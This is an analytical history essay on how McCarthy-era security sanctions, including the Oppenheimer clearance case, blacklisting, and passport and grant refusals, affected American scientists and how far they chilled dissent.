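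### The Gray board's decision

On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members agreed that he was loyal, and the majority, Gray and Morgan, credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". They still refused him for four reasons: disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, disturbing conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme, and a lack of candour in his testimony.

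Their evidence that Oppenheimer was susceptible to influence included an episode from 1949. He had confirmed to HUAC in closed session that he had once described the physicist Bernard Peters as a dangerous Communist. When the testimony leaked, Condon and others protested, and Oppenheimer in effect retracted it in a letter to a newspaper.

The board rejected the most serious accusations about the hydrogen bomb. It found that Oppenheimer had not urged scientists to stay away from the project or refused to cooperate after Truman's decision. The AEC itself had ordered the committee's reports to be circulated at Los Alamos. The remaining complaint was about his attitude. The majority believed that work would have started sooner if he had given the programme his "enthusiastic support", and that he had affected other scientists by not telling them he had dropped his opposition. It also wrote that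 "no man should be tried for the expression of his opinions". These positions are hard to reconcile, because an adviser who thinks a programme is wrong can show enthusiasm for it only by hiding his opinion. Garrison asked how any scientist could risk advising a government that might later weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program".

Evans, the dissenter, accepted nearly all the facts in the charges. But he wrote that the AEC had known most of them when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer now had fewer Communist friends and better judgement. Refusing him clearance, Evans wrote, would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". Gray thought Evans's first draft so badly written that he had Robb, the lawyer who had argued against Oppenheimer, help revise it. Polenberg suggests this may be why the dissent fails to answer some of the majority's main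 arguments.

### The commission's decision

The AEC's five commissioners made the final decision on 29 June, voting four to one against Oppenheimer. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed a majority opinion that rested on his character and associations. They gave six examples of falsehood or contradiction, beginning with the story he told Pash, and objected to his continuing friendship with Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris the previous December. They wrote that he was "of course, entitled to his opinion" on the hydrogen bomb and that neither they nor the Gray board had attached importance to it, though this is hard to defend as a description of the Gray board's report.

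The hydrogen bomb also came up as a question of Oppenheimer's honesty. One of the six examples concerned a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the committee member who had missed the 1949 meeting. Seaborg had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back from developing the bomb. Oppenheimer left this out of his report to the AEC, and in 1954 he testified that he had not known Seaborg's view. Robb then produced the letter, which had been in Oppenheimer's own files.

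Thomas Murray voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion. He opposed penalizing Oppenheimer for his advice more firmly than any other commissioner except Smyth, arguing that the government can command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and that punishing errors of judgement would be dangerous. Yet he was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. Murray measured the loyalty of people in secret work by their obedience to security rules, so a man could be disloyal without ever betraying a secret or wishing to. Oppenheimer had broken the rules on associations and misled investigators.

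Henry Smyth, a physicist and the lone dissenter, used a much narrower test. He defined a security risk as someone who might reveal secrets, and considered character and friendships only as evidence of that risk. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years without finding a leak. Smyth called the lie to Pash "inexcusable", but it was old, Oppenheimer regretted it, and nothing like it had happened since. He found the other examples weak, and two of them depended on a garbled transcript.

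Smyth's test is better because it gives officials less room to punish a person for something else. But the majority had a fair point that investigators trying to catch a spy depend on honest answers, and Oppenheimer admitted that his refusal to name Chevalier had delayed them.

### Whether it was retaliation

The easiest part of the case for calling the decision retaliation is showing that officials resented Oppenheimer's advice. Strauss had lobbied against the committee's report in 1949. In 1952 Borden had commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb programme that blamed Oppenheimer for delays. Nichols, in his letter, described him as the "most powerful" member of the opposition. The best argument against the charge of retaliation is that other people gave the same advice and kept their clearances. Rabi, who had called the bomb evil, succeeded him as the committee's chairman. But no other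 member combined Oppenheimer's influence with such a vulnerable past, so an official who wanted to weaken the opposition had good reason to start with him.

The evidence against Oppenheimer was old, which also suggests retaliation. The AEC had cleared him in 1947 despite his Communist past, and the FBI had known since 1946 that he had lied to Pash. The government can argue that Eisenhower's 1953 order set a stricter standard and that no board had ever tested the evidence under oath. McCarthy's interest in the case gave officials another motive to act. These are good reasons for a new review, but they do not explain why Strauss worked so hard to control its result.

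Strauss's conduct is strong evidence that he was biased, but Oppenheimer's advice may not have been the cause. Oppenheimer had humiliated him at a congressional hearing in 1949 over exports of radioactive isotopes, and Strauss seems to have sincerely distrusted him. Strauss also had only one of the five votes. Murray rejected the hydrogen bomb charge outright but still voted against Oppenheimer, and Zuckert relied on the record as a whole.

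The hardest claim to prove is that Oppenheimer would have kept his clearance if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. An unknown physicist who lied to a security officer about a spy's approach would probably have lost his clearance, and few people would have called it retaliation. Even Groves, who had chosen Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, testified that he "would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today". But officials had put up with the lie for years while they wanted his help. In March 1954 the defence proposed restoring his clearance and not consulting him until his contract ran out in June. Strauss and Nichols refused, although the proposal would have kept new secrets from him. They were willing to drop the charges if he resigned, which suggests that they wanted him gone more than a public verdict.

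The Gray board penalised Oppenheimer's advice, because it listed his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its controlling reasons. The commission's decision is harder to judge. Its stated grounds included real misconduct that might have justified the decision on its own in a fair hearing. But the people who started and steered the case had opposed his advice for years, and they probably would not have pursued an ally over the same old lie. On balance this was retaliation, and Oppenheimer's falsehoods made it much easier to carry out.

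### The 2022 order

On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, secretary of the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, cancelled the 1954 decision on procedural grounds. She concluded that the AEC had broken its own rules and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". In her public statement, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she also pointed to evidence of bias that had emerged over the years.

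Granholm's order did not decide whether a fair board would have cleared Oppenheimer, or whether he lost his clearance because of his advice. The historian Barton Bernstein, who helped to get many of the case's documents declassified, criticised her for avoiding a close examination of Oppenheimer himself. Bernstein believes that Oppenheimer lied when he denied having belonged to the Communist Party. If so, the case against his honesty was stronger than the Gray board knew, since it had found no evidence that he was a member. Oppenheimer died in 1967, so no new board could question him about it.

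## Blacklisting and other exclusions without a hearing

Blacklisting is a shared refusal by employers, funders or officials to deal with a person, usually without a hearing. Unlike a loyalty or clearance case, it lacks a written charge, an identifiable decision-maker, a record that the person can see, and an appeal. Robert Oppenheimer at least received written charges and knew who would judge him, but many other scientists lost posts, grants or the freedom to travel with far less explanation.

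Blacklisting doesn't require a list, or even an agreement. If twenty physics departments each decide privately that a candidate would bring trouble, the candidate is as unemployable as if the departments had met and voted. Few cases lacked all four safeguards. A passport refusal, for instance, came from a known official, and some applicants could ask for a hearing. Academic hiring came closest to lacking all four.

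### University posts

Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, was a physicist who had also worked at Los Alamos. In 1947 he denied a newspaper's claim that he was a Communist. Two years later he admitted having been a party member in the 1930s, as Restricted Data's *A Tale of Two Oppenheimers* (2012) recounts. He made the admission to HUAC, the congressional committee that had pursued Condon. Before he left for Washington, he had drafted a letter resigning from the University of Minnesota, hoping not to need it. According to the Star Tribune's *Oppenheimer*, the university's president told the press that he had accepted the resignation as soon as news of the hearing arrived.

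Minnesota had a real grievance because Frank had lied to its officials about the 1947 story, but the lie does less to explain his later exclusion from university teaching. There had never been a ruling against him, yet according to the Nuclear Museum he could not find another university teaching post for a decade. He raised cattle in Colorado and later taught science at a small high school. The Los Angeles Times' *Physicist Frank Oppenheimer Dies at 72* reports that he claimed the government kept questioning his neighbours about him, and that they still made him head of their 13-subscriber telephone company. He returned to university life in 1961, at the University of Colorado, according to the Caltech Archives' *Frank Oppenheimer Oral History Interview*.

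David Bohm, a former student of Robert Oppenheimer, was an assistant professor at Princeton when HUAC questioned him in 1949 about Communist activity at Berkeley during the war. He refused to answer, citing the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Princeton at first defended him. *Rally ’Round the Cannon* (Lange, 2025) quotes the university's statement that colleagues regarded him as "a thorough American" and that the physics department did no secret work. After he was indicted for contempt of Congress in December 1950, the university suspended him with pay. A court acquitted him on 31 May 1951 and Princeton reinstated him, but it did not renew his contract when it ended that year.

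Physics Today's *The man who explained quantum mechanics* states that no other American university would hire Bohm. Freire's *Science and exile* more cautiously says that Bohm felt he could not get another American post and so looked abroad. People who expect to be turned away stop applying, which makes a blacklist harder to prove because there are no rejections to count.

Bohm went to the University of São Paulo with recommendations from Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer. Less than a month after he arrived, a US consular official took his passport, which kept him from defending his new interpretation of quantum mechanics at foreign conferences, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. He left Brazil in 1955 as a Brazilian citizen, worked in Israel and then settled in England. He regained his American citizenship in 1986. Freire thinks Bohm's exile mattered less to the cold reception of his theory than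 the attitudes of physicists, most of whom considered questions of interpretation settled or merely philosophical.

### Passports

The chemist Linus Pauling's case comes closer to punishment for dissent than Bohm's or Frank Oppenheimer's. In February 1950 he spoke at Carnegie Hall against Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and that November he told a California senate committee why he objected to loyalty oaths. In January 1952 he applied for a passport to attend a London meeting on the structure of proteins, where his discoveries were a main subject. Ruth Shipley, head of the State Department's Passport Office, refused. She wrote that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*.

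In an interview in the Academy of Achievement's *Linus Pauling*, Pauling later recalled another explanation for the passport refusal, that his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough. Yet a few months earlier, Soviet chemists had denounced his theory of chemical bonds as "hostile to the Marxist view". Senator Wayne Morse and Einstein criticised the refusal. On his fourth attempt, Pauling got a limited passport for England and France, but too late for the meeting.

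When Pauling later asked to go to India, State Department officials outlined allegations to him when he visited. Shipley then wrote that he had been "unable to answer" them. In a letter to the Secretary of State, Pauling (1954) complained that her letter contained several incorrect statements. The department refused him again on 1 October 1954. Later that month he learned that he had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he received a passport in time for the ceremony. The department relented, after nearly three years, because refusing him had become embarrassing.

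In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the State Department's power to refuse passports. A 1952 law had made it illegal to leave the country without a passport during a declared emergency. Under regulations issued that year, the department could refuse passports to Communists and to people it thought were advancing the Communist movement. Applicants could have an informal hearing, but the department could also demand a sworn statement about party membership. The artist Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl declined to give one.

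The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, so only Congress could authorise limits on it, and courts should read that authority narrowly. Congress had given the Secretary of State a general power over passports. In the majority's view, the department had mostly used that power to refuse people whose citizenship or allegiance was in doubt, or who were breaking the law. The majority therefore concluded that the power did not cover refusing people for their beliefs or associations. Justice Clark, for the dissenters, replied that the department had refused passports to Communists on security grounds in peacetime, and that Congress had accepted this when it passed the 1952 law.

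The majority did not decide whether Congress could explicitly ban such travel or what a fair hearing would require, a question it also avoided in the companion case, *Dayton v. Dulles*. The ruling removed a reason for refusing passports but did not give applicants a right to see the evidence. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court went further and struck down a law that barred members of registered Communist organisations from using passports.

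### Grants for unclassified research

In June 1952 the Public Health Service, which administered the government's medical research grants, began refusing grants to scientists on loyalty grounds, even when their work involved no secrets. Researchers had heard only rumours of this until April 1954, when Oveta Culp Hobby, the secretary of health, education and welfare, confirmed that her department did not investigate applicants but did deny support where it saw a "serious question" of loyalty. *A Legacy of Advocacy Is Born as AAI Confronts McCarthyism* (Peery and Emrich, 2013) reports that, by her figures, the department refused fewer than 30 people in two years, while the grants supported 14,000 scientists a year.

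Few scientists were refused, but those who were had almost no means of defence. The Harvard biochemist John Edsall recalled in *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, published in The Scientist, that they could learn only that the decision rested on reports in their security files from unknown informers. They had no chance to rebut it.

Pauling was among them. In notes from 1956, transcribed on FromThePage, he described how the service cancelled his grants and someone suggested that he and his associates apply separately for parts of the work. The service approved the associates' applications within three days, with more money and more time. It took Pauling a week to realise that he had failed a political test. Since the service still funded the research, it is unclear what the test was protecting.

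The White House eventually asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. A committee under Julius Stratton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in April 1956, according to Physics Today. It recommended judging applicants for unclassified research on their scientific integrity and competence and on the merits of their programme. The committee said that officials should send any evidence of illegal disloyalty to law enforcement, and that an allegation alone should not affect a grant. If the government thought an allegation serious enough to act on, it should bring formal charges and produce its evidence in an open hearing. The administration accepted these principles that August, which ended the Public Health Service's policy after about four years.

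The National Science Foundation's *Recent Developments Affecting the Scientific Community* (1956) describes a less arbitrary rule that had been available all along. The foundation's policy was to refuse avowed Communists, people whom a court or an authorised official had found to be Communists, and people convicted of crimes such as espionage. This still excluded some people for their politics, but it relied on an admission or an official finding rather than rumour.

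The 1956 reform covered grants and contracts, but the health department kept excluding people in other ways. The Harvard Crimson's *HEW Black lists Five at Harvard* (1969) describes a list of 48 researchers whom the department barred from its committees on research and grants. "No one knows whether he is on the blacklist or not," said George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard. A scientist never invited to join a committee would have had no reason to suspect he was on the list.

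### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, then known in America as Hsue-shen Tsien, was a Chinese-born rocket expert at Caltech and a founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1949 he decided to seek American citizenship. The following year the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and he lost his security clearance, according to the Linda Hall Library. He decided to go home to China. The Immigration Service arrested him as he was about to leave and held him for two weeks, his mentor Theodore von Kármán recalled in *Dr. Tsien of Red China*.

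The government then tried to deport him but also refused to let him leave. According to Seton Hall University, immigration officials wanted him out, while defence officials thought his knowledge too valuable to give to China. For five years he could not leave Los Angeles. FBI agents opened his mail, bugged his telephone and followed his family, though he continued to teach at Caltech. In 1955 the United States let him go to China in exchange for 11 American prisoners held there, and he later led missile work in China.

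Qian kept his university post and had deportation hearings, so he was not blacklisted in the strict sense. But the hearings did not settle his position for years, and two parts of the government could each block what the other wanted. The defence officials had reason to worry about what he knew. If he was dangerous in China, though, it was reckless to withdraw his clearance on an old accusation when he had been planning to become an American.

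### How a cleared person stayed excluded

The immunologist Elvin Kabat continued to suffer losses after winning his loyalty case. In 1947 he took a part-time consultancy at a Veterans Administration hospital, which required a loyalty investigation. An unnamed informant told the FBI that he had been a Communist ten years earlier. Kabat, who had never joined the party, later identified the informant as James Sumner, a Nobel laureate who had been a research fellow with him in Sweden. The Veterans Administration dismissed Kabat and notified the local passport office, and his passport was revoked. He appealed to the Loyalty Review Board and got the job back.

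Kabat did not get his passport back, and in 1951 he missed a congress in Zurich where he was to give a plenary lecture. When Truman made the loyalty test stricter that year, Kabat resigned from the hospital rather than go through the process again. In 1953 the Public Health Service turned down his grant renewal and ended his other grants. Officials offered to reconsider the application if it came without his name, and he refused. The navy, which had secrets to protect, promptly took over his funding through its Office of Naval Research and continued it for 17 years.

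The accusation against Kabat had spread from one agency to another without news of his acquittal. An acquittal could also leave an employer's concerns unresolved. A court acquitted Bohm because he had a right not to answer HUAC, which did not settle for Princeton whether he had been a Communist. Mullet (2001) interviewed Rossi Lomanitz, another of Robert Oppenheimer's students, who was also acquitted of contempt but was still blacklisted from academic work. Acquittals also brought more of the publicity that cautious deans wanted to avoid.

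### The universities' defence

One of the universities' two main arguments was that they had to protect their reputations. John Wheeler, the physicist who had invited Bohm to Princeton, called the university "gauche" in how it handled Bohm but sympathised with its wish to be known for unbiased inquiry rather than "blind loyalty to one ideology or another". The other was that party members submitted to discipline on matters of belief and so could not be honest scholars. Much of the press agreed that membership alone should bar a professor, according to The Harvard Crimson's *AAUP States Academic Freedom Standards Review*.

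A teacher who takes orders about what is true should not be teaching, but the argument about party discipline applies only to current members who follow the party line in their work, and a university can check for that by reading the work. Frank Oppenheimer said he had left the party before he joined the bomb project. Ohio State University fired Byron Darling in 1953 for invoking the Fifth Amendment, which shows little more than caution about prosecutors. The American Association of University Professors censured Ohio State for the firing. Ohio State's president protested that the association had denied the university a fair hearing because it had relied on the public record and sent nobody to investigate.

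Universities could refuse to give in. When Robert Oppenheimer's secret testimony against Bernard Peters leaked in 1949, the University of Rochester's conservative president, Alan Valentine, told Oppenheimer to produce evidence or retract, and threatened to sue. AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) recounts that Rochester kept Peters and soon promoted him. But the State Department made it hard for him to travel for his cosmic-ray research, and he left for a post in India in 1951.

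### Why a lost job offer is hard to put right

A scientist whom nobody hires has no job for a court or board to restore. A dismissed scientist can name the employer, the date and the salary, and a court or board can order reinstatement, as the Loyalty Review Board did for Kabat.

Suppose Martin, the invented metallurgist who once paid dues to a relief fund for Spain, applies to twenty universities, each of which would normally have a 10% chance of making him an offer. If those chances are independent, bad luck alone would lead all twenty to reject him about 12% of the time, so twenty rejections would look suspicious without proving that he was blacklisted. Each university could truthfully say that it would probably have rejected him anyway. Even if Martin could prove that one of them had acted on a rumour, a court would have to displace the person that university hired or guess what the lost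 chance was worth.

Passport and grant refusals were easier to stop because each depended on one office applying one policy, which a court or the White House could change, though neither could restore the years people had lost. A rule could have made the passport office return Kabat's passport on the day he won his appeal, for example. Academic hiring had no central policy to change. No comparable rule could have made a university hire Bohm, and Frank Oppenheimer had to wait until one department was willing to take him.

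## How far Cold War sanctions silenced scientists

Most American scientists never lost a clearance, a passport or a post. It is hard to establish whether the treatment of those who did frightened the rest into silence, because people who keep quiet leave few records. In *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, Tan and Wang (2024) quote the historian Ellen Schrecker's view that the main impact of McCarthyism may lie in "what did not happen rather than in what did", such as books nobody wrote. She may be right, but unwritten books are difficult to count, and some people may have written nothing because they had nothing to say rather than because they were afraid.

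### What would show a chilling effect

Suppose 30 of the 100 physicists at a laboratory sign a public letter on arms control in 1946, and only 10 sign a similar letter in 1951. Fear could explain the drop, but so could the Korean War, which hardened many people's views of the Soviet Union, or a change of staff after the laboratory stopped hiring anyone with left-wing friends.

To separate these causes, a researcher needs a comparison group that lived through the same events without facing the same threat. If signatures at a similar British laboratory fell from 30 to 25, world events might account for 5 of the 20 missing American names. To attribute the other 15 to the threat, the researcher would still have to show that those people had kept their old opinions.

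Economists have recently used this method on their own profession. In early 2025 a "stop list" of words that the US government had flagged became public. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then used flagged terms about gender, race and the environment less often than other American and British economists did. The result was similar when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding. The researchers think self-censorship explains the drop better than cancelled grants.

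There seems to be no comparable study of what American physicists said in public around 1950. The evidence from that time consists mainly of interviews and surveys of other groups, and the records of scientists' organisations.

### Interviews in Washington

*Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952) gives the most detailed picture of caution. The two social psychologists reported interviews with 70 federal employees of professional rank in Washington and 15 university teachers. They deliberately used an unrepresentative sample, approaching people through mutual acquaintances to find those who would talk frankly, sometimes for hours.

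Interviewers began by asking each respondent to think of a colleague who was certainly loyal and to imagine him coming for advice. In the scenario, the colleague had just learned that a friendly neighbour was accused of being a Communist, and he had a fairly attractive job offer outside the government. The interviewers asked whether he should take the job, go to the security officers, or wait. They then made the colleague's situation worse, first with a letter of inquiry and then with charges and suspension. They also asked whether respondents would take their own advice.

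Three respondents show how much the answers varied. One would stay and fight any accusation on principle, and saw no need for precautions. The second would report to the officials at once because "it would look well", and he thought the investigations entirely beneficial. The third could not decide. He had noticed people glancing around before they talked politics, and was shocked to catch himself doing it too. Both the second and third men had become careful about what they said, so a simple count of cautious people would have grouped them together, but only the third was clearly holding back opinions he wanted to express.

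Some precautions were extreme. One person burned old copies of a left-wing magazine while moving house. Another began taking an earlier bus because the regulars on his usual one discussed politics. A third recalled that a year or two earlier his office had openly debated whether Communist China should join the United Nations, and said he would now be astonished to hear anyone argue in favour. Respondents thought a federal employee should avoid certain subjects, including atomic energy.

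Jahoda and Cook also asked respondents who was likely to attract unfounded suspicion. Democrats and Republicans alike often named people who joined voluntary organisations with social purposes. One respondent seriously advised federal employees to join nothing except the Knights of Columbus and perhaps the Masons. The Federation of American Scientists, the main political body for physicists, was the kind of organisation the respondents had learned to avoid.

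Jahoda and Cook suggested that the programme affected people most when they had watched a colleague suffer through an investigation before finally being cleared. One respondent described an elderly woman who became violently ill while her case dragged on for more than a year, although the board treated her carefully and cleared her. But several of the university teachers took heart from the professors at the University of California who had refused to sign a loyalty oath.

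Jahoda and Cook pointed out that these interviews cannot show how common any of this was. The most frightened people may have stayed out of the study. Two refused to take part, and two others hesitated because they suspected that the interviewer worked for the FBI. On the other hand, Jahoda and Cook deliberately gave most of their space to signs of change. They did not report how many of the 85 were scientists. A later article on federal employees, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, still offered only suggestions, explaining that apparently nobody else had been able to study the psychological effects since.

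### The survey of college teachers

The largest study of fear from the period covered social scientists. In 1954, Robert Hutchins, president of the Fund for the Republic, a foundation that defended civil liberties, declared that the "entire teaching profession" was intimidated. The foundation then paid for a survey to test his claim. In the spring of 1955, interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges and universities (Tiede, 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*). The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens published the results in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*.

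Seven questions measured apprehension. Some were about worries, such as that a student might pass on a distorted version of the teacher's political views. Others were about precautions, such as toning down a piece of writing to avoid controversy. About half the sample reported neither, about a third reported only worries, and about a sixth reported both.

Hutchins had clearly exaggerated, but a sixth of the sample is still roughly 400 people. Nobody had asked the same questions before the Cold War, so the survey could not show how much of this caution was new. Two reviewers, Herbert Kelman and Angus Campbell, disagreed about whether it supported Hutchins. Lazarsfeld seems to have found the level of apprehension surprisingly low. It may have been higher earlier, since the interviews took place a few months after the Senate censured McCarthy. The survey also missed teachers who had lost their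 jobs and left the profession.

Lazarsfeld and Thielens thought it unwise to ask professors directly about left-wing views, so they asked whether a college should dismiss an admitted Communist or allow socialist student groups. Professors who gave more tolerant answers tended to be more apprehensive. Fear was therefore greatest among the people most likely to dissent, and an average for the whole profession understates how much it affected them.

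Tolerance and apprehension were both more common at better colleges, though apprehension dropped at the very best. Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised the project, suggested that administrators there protected their staff more firmly. This is plausible, but the survey did not properly measure how administrators behaved.

The figures do not easily apply to physicists. Lazarsfeld and Thielens chose social scientists because they assumed this group had been under greater threat. A physicist could teach mechanics for years without mentioning Communism, which lowered the risk, but was also much more likely to need a security clearance, which raised it. The survey cannot show which effect was larger.

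Gellhorn came closer to studying the right population in *Security, Loyalty, and Science*. He drew on two years of research and many interviews with scientists, administrators and defence officials, and asked, among other things, whether "fear of the smear" discouraged scientists from public service. But his book appeared in 1950, before the loyalty test became stricter and before the Oppenheimer hearing.

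### What the public would tolerate

Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954* measured the attitudes of the public, though it is often cited as evidence of the era's conformity. It combined a national cross-section with a sample of local leaders such as mayors and union presidents, about 6,500 people in all according to The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*. Interviewers asked whether a Communist, a socialist or an opponent of religion should be allowed to make a public speech, have a book in the public library or teach at a college, according to Smith's *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items* (2009).

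Only 6% of the public thought a college should keep a professor who admitted to being a Communist, compared with 35% of the social scientists in the 1955 survey. Community leaders were more tolerant than the public on other questions. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community* reported that they were about twice as likely as the public to allow a speech against religion.

A dissenting scientist could therefore expect little public sympathy if his enemies labeled him a Communist. But public intolerance doesn't show how many people kept quiet. Only 1% of Stouffer's respondents named either Communists or restricted civil liberties among their worries, perhaps because most people had no risky opinions to express. According to Heterodox Academy's summary of later research by James Gibson, Americans have come to feel less free to speak than they did in the McCarthy era, even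 though intolerance may be less widespread.

Stouffer knew the risks personally. While he was preparing the study, officials threatened to revoke the clearance he held as a Defense Department consultant.

### Statistics from other professions

The best quantitative evidence of silence in this period comes from Hollywood. Tan and Wang compared accused actors with similar actors who had appeared in the same films. After the accusations, the accused appeared in about one fewer title per year, a drop roughly equal to the average number of titles. Tan and Wang also used software to compare descriptions of films from 1930 to 1960 with known progressive and conservative films. The average film became much less progressive after 1950 and recovered later in the decade. This pattern held when they excluded films about Communism.

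This looks like a chilling effect on people nobody had accused. Studios seem to have acted before they lost any money, since films associated with accused people did no worse at the box office. But Tan and Wang had no unaffected film industry to compare with, and they call their evidence that McCarthyism caused the change in content suggestive. Physicists were also in a different position, because they didn't need a sponsor or bank to approve a letter to a newspaper.

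Tan and Wang mention one earlier quantitative study of scientists, by Moser and Parsa (2022), which examined how persecution affected research output. Output is a poor measure of dissent, since a physicist who gives up politics may have more time to write papers.

Historians can also see a chilling effect where none existed. *McCarthyism and the Mathematization of Economics* disputes the view, accepted by many historians, that economists turned to mathematics partly because equations looked politically safe. It argues that there is no good evidence for this view and that the existing evidence suggests it is false.

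### The federation's change of strategy

The Federation of American Scientists provides the clearest sign of a retreat among physicists. In 1946 its members campaigned publicly for civilian control of atomic energy and won. As anticommunism grew, they came to rely on private negotiation with officials over narrower aims. Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* that this approach seemed to soften the loyalty investigations at first, but over time made scientists lose their influence on policy. According to Physics World's review of the book, most scientists who came under suspicion insisted on their own loyalty instead of questioning the system.

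The retreat took time and was only partial. When HUAC attacked Edward Condon in March 1948, the federation's chairman called the report a "deliberate smear", and the federation urged members to write to Congress. According to Wang, some 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in Condon's honour. By 1952 the federation was again protesting loudly. It publicised Linus Pauling's passport refusal and issued a report on about sixty foreign scientists whose visas the government had refused or delayed indefinitely. It estimated that the true number was more than three times as large.

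In *Science in the McCarthy Period*, the historian Lawrence Badash concludes from these campaigns that scientists had by then given up on quiet diplomacy. He sees the period as one in which they learned to protest, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of retreat. The subject of the protests explains part of the disagreement. In 1946 the federation was fighting over who should control the bomb. The 1952 protests that Badash describes were about passports and visas, and scientists were defending their ability to do their jobs. A physicist could complain about a colleague's visa without taking a position on the hydrogen bomb.

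### Dissent that continued

Besides complaining about visas, many scientists resisted the sanctions in other ways. In 1953 the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science made Condon their president, despite his years of trouble with HUAC. When the CIA's deputy director for science, Paul Lee, lost his clearance for refusing to name left-wing friends, about a dozen scientists testified for him, one of them from a stretcher, and he got it back. In 1955 the biochemist John Edsall announced that he would take no money from any agency that refused unclassified grants on political grounds.

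Dissent over the bomb also became prominent again. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. He was one of four Americans among its eleven signatories, along with Pauling, the physicist Percy Bridgman and the geneticist Hermann Muller. The manifesto led to a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, the first of a long series.

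Later in 1955 the AEC tried to silence Muller, who was known for warning about radiation from bomb tests, but this brought more attention to his views. It stopped him from giving a paper at a conference in Geneva, having objected to his mention of Hiroshima. Muller attended anyway and got a standing ovation. The AEC apologised, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the paper.

Pauling organized the largest protest. In 1957 he began collecting scientists' signatures for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and about 2,000 Americans signed the first version. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped him gather the signatures. He refused, and the subcommittee did not charge him with contempt. The petition shows that thousands of scientists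 were willing to oppose government policy in public, but not how many others agreed and were afraid to sign.

Government advisers disagreed with official policy too. After the Oppenheimer decision, many people expected scientists to refuse to advise the government, but Badash finds little evidence that they did. In 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, led an official study of a test ban and supported one, which Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss strongly opposed. Bethe kept his influence, but President Eisenhower had become interested in a ban himself, so Bethe's advice was much more welcome at the White House than Oppenheimer's had been in 1949.

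The best-known dissenters were unusually well protected. All four American signatories of the Russell-Einstein manifesto had Nobel Prizes, and Edsall was a noted Harvard professor. Badash names one graduate student, Barbara Bachmann, who turned down an AEC fellowship in 1950 because Congress required a loyalty check, and he calls such a case almost unheard of. Students may have been less interested in politics than their professors, but they also had far more to lose, since losing a fellowship could force them out of science. A Nobel laureate could usually replace a lost grant.

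### Money and belief

Military funding, as well as fear of loyalty boards, may help explain the retreat after 1946. *Retreating from Science* states that the Defense Department was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering from 1945 to 1970. Physics World's reviewer points out that most American scientists sought to serve the military, if only by taking its research money. A physicist whose laboratory depended on the navy had good reason to avoid criticising weapons policy, even if he had no left-wing past and no fear of an investigation.

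The two explanations are hard to separate, because the same officials often controlled both the money and access to secrets. The dissenters of the late 1950s offer slight evidence that funding mattered. Pauling was a chemist, Muller a geneticist and Edsall a biochemist, and their fields relied less on military contracts than physics did. But radioactive fallout was partly a biological problem, so geneticists and biochemists had a reason to speak out regardless of who funded them.

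Some scientists had also changed their minds, or had never objected. The Soviet bomb, the Fuchs case and the Korean War gave loyal people reasons to accept stricter security. The overwhelming majority of Jahoda and Cook's respondents thought some security measures were necessary. In the 1955 survey, Tiede found that about 40% of members of the American Association of University Professors favored dismissing an admitted Communist and about 40% opposed it. The association's silence during the worst years of dismissals may therefore have reflected division among its members as well as timid leadership.

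Sincere belief cannot explain everything, because some people told interviewers they were hiding their opinions. Belief can also result from fear. Jahoda and Cook thought that people who adopt a rule under pressure may come to believe in it, and some of their respondents noticed this happening to themselves. A survey taken a few years later would have counted these people as genuine supporters of the programme.

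The federation's campaign had other reasons to fade. It had won civilian control, and its larger goal of international control depended on an agreement with the Soviet Union that had become very unlikely by 1948. Some physicists probably just returned to their research.

### Which kinds of dissent fell

Sanctions probably discouraged left-wing political activity most, especially joining organisations and signing their petitions. The evidence is strongest for federal employees, because people in Washington described such changes in their own behaviour. It is reasonable to infer a similar effect on scientists who needed clearances, since officials investigated them over the same kinds of association, but its size is unknown.

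Organised public campaigning by physicists on weapons policy also declined after 1946. Wang's history is fairly strong evidence of the decline, but fear was only one of several causes, and nobody has measured how much it contributed. Such dissent returned after 1955. People may have been waiting until it was safer to speak out, but a simpler explanation is that fallout from the large hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 had given them something new to protest about.

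Scientists, particularly senior ones, largely continued to protest against the sanctions themselves. Junior scientists are nearly absent from the record, which is reason to suspect, but not proof, that they were more afraid.

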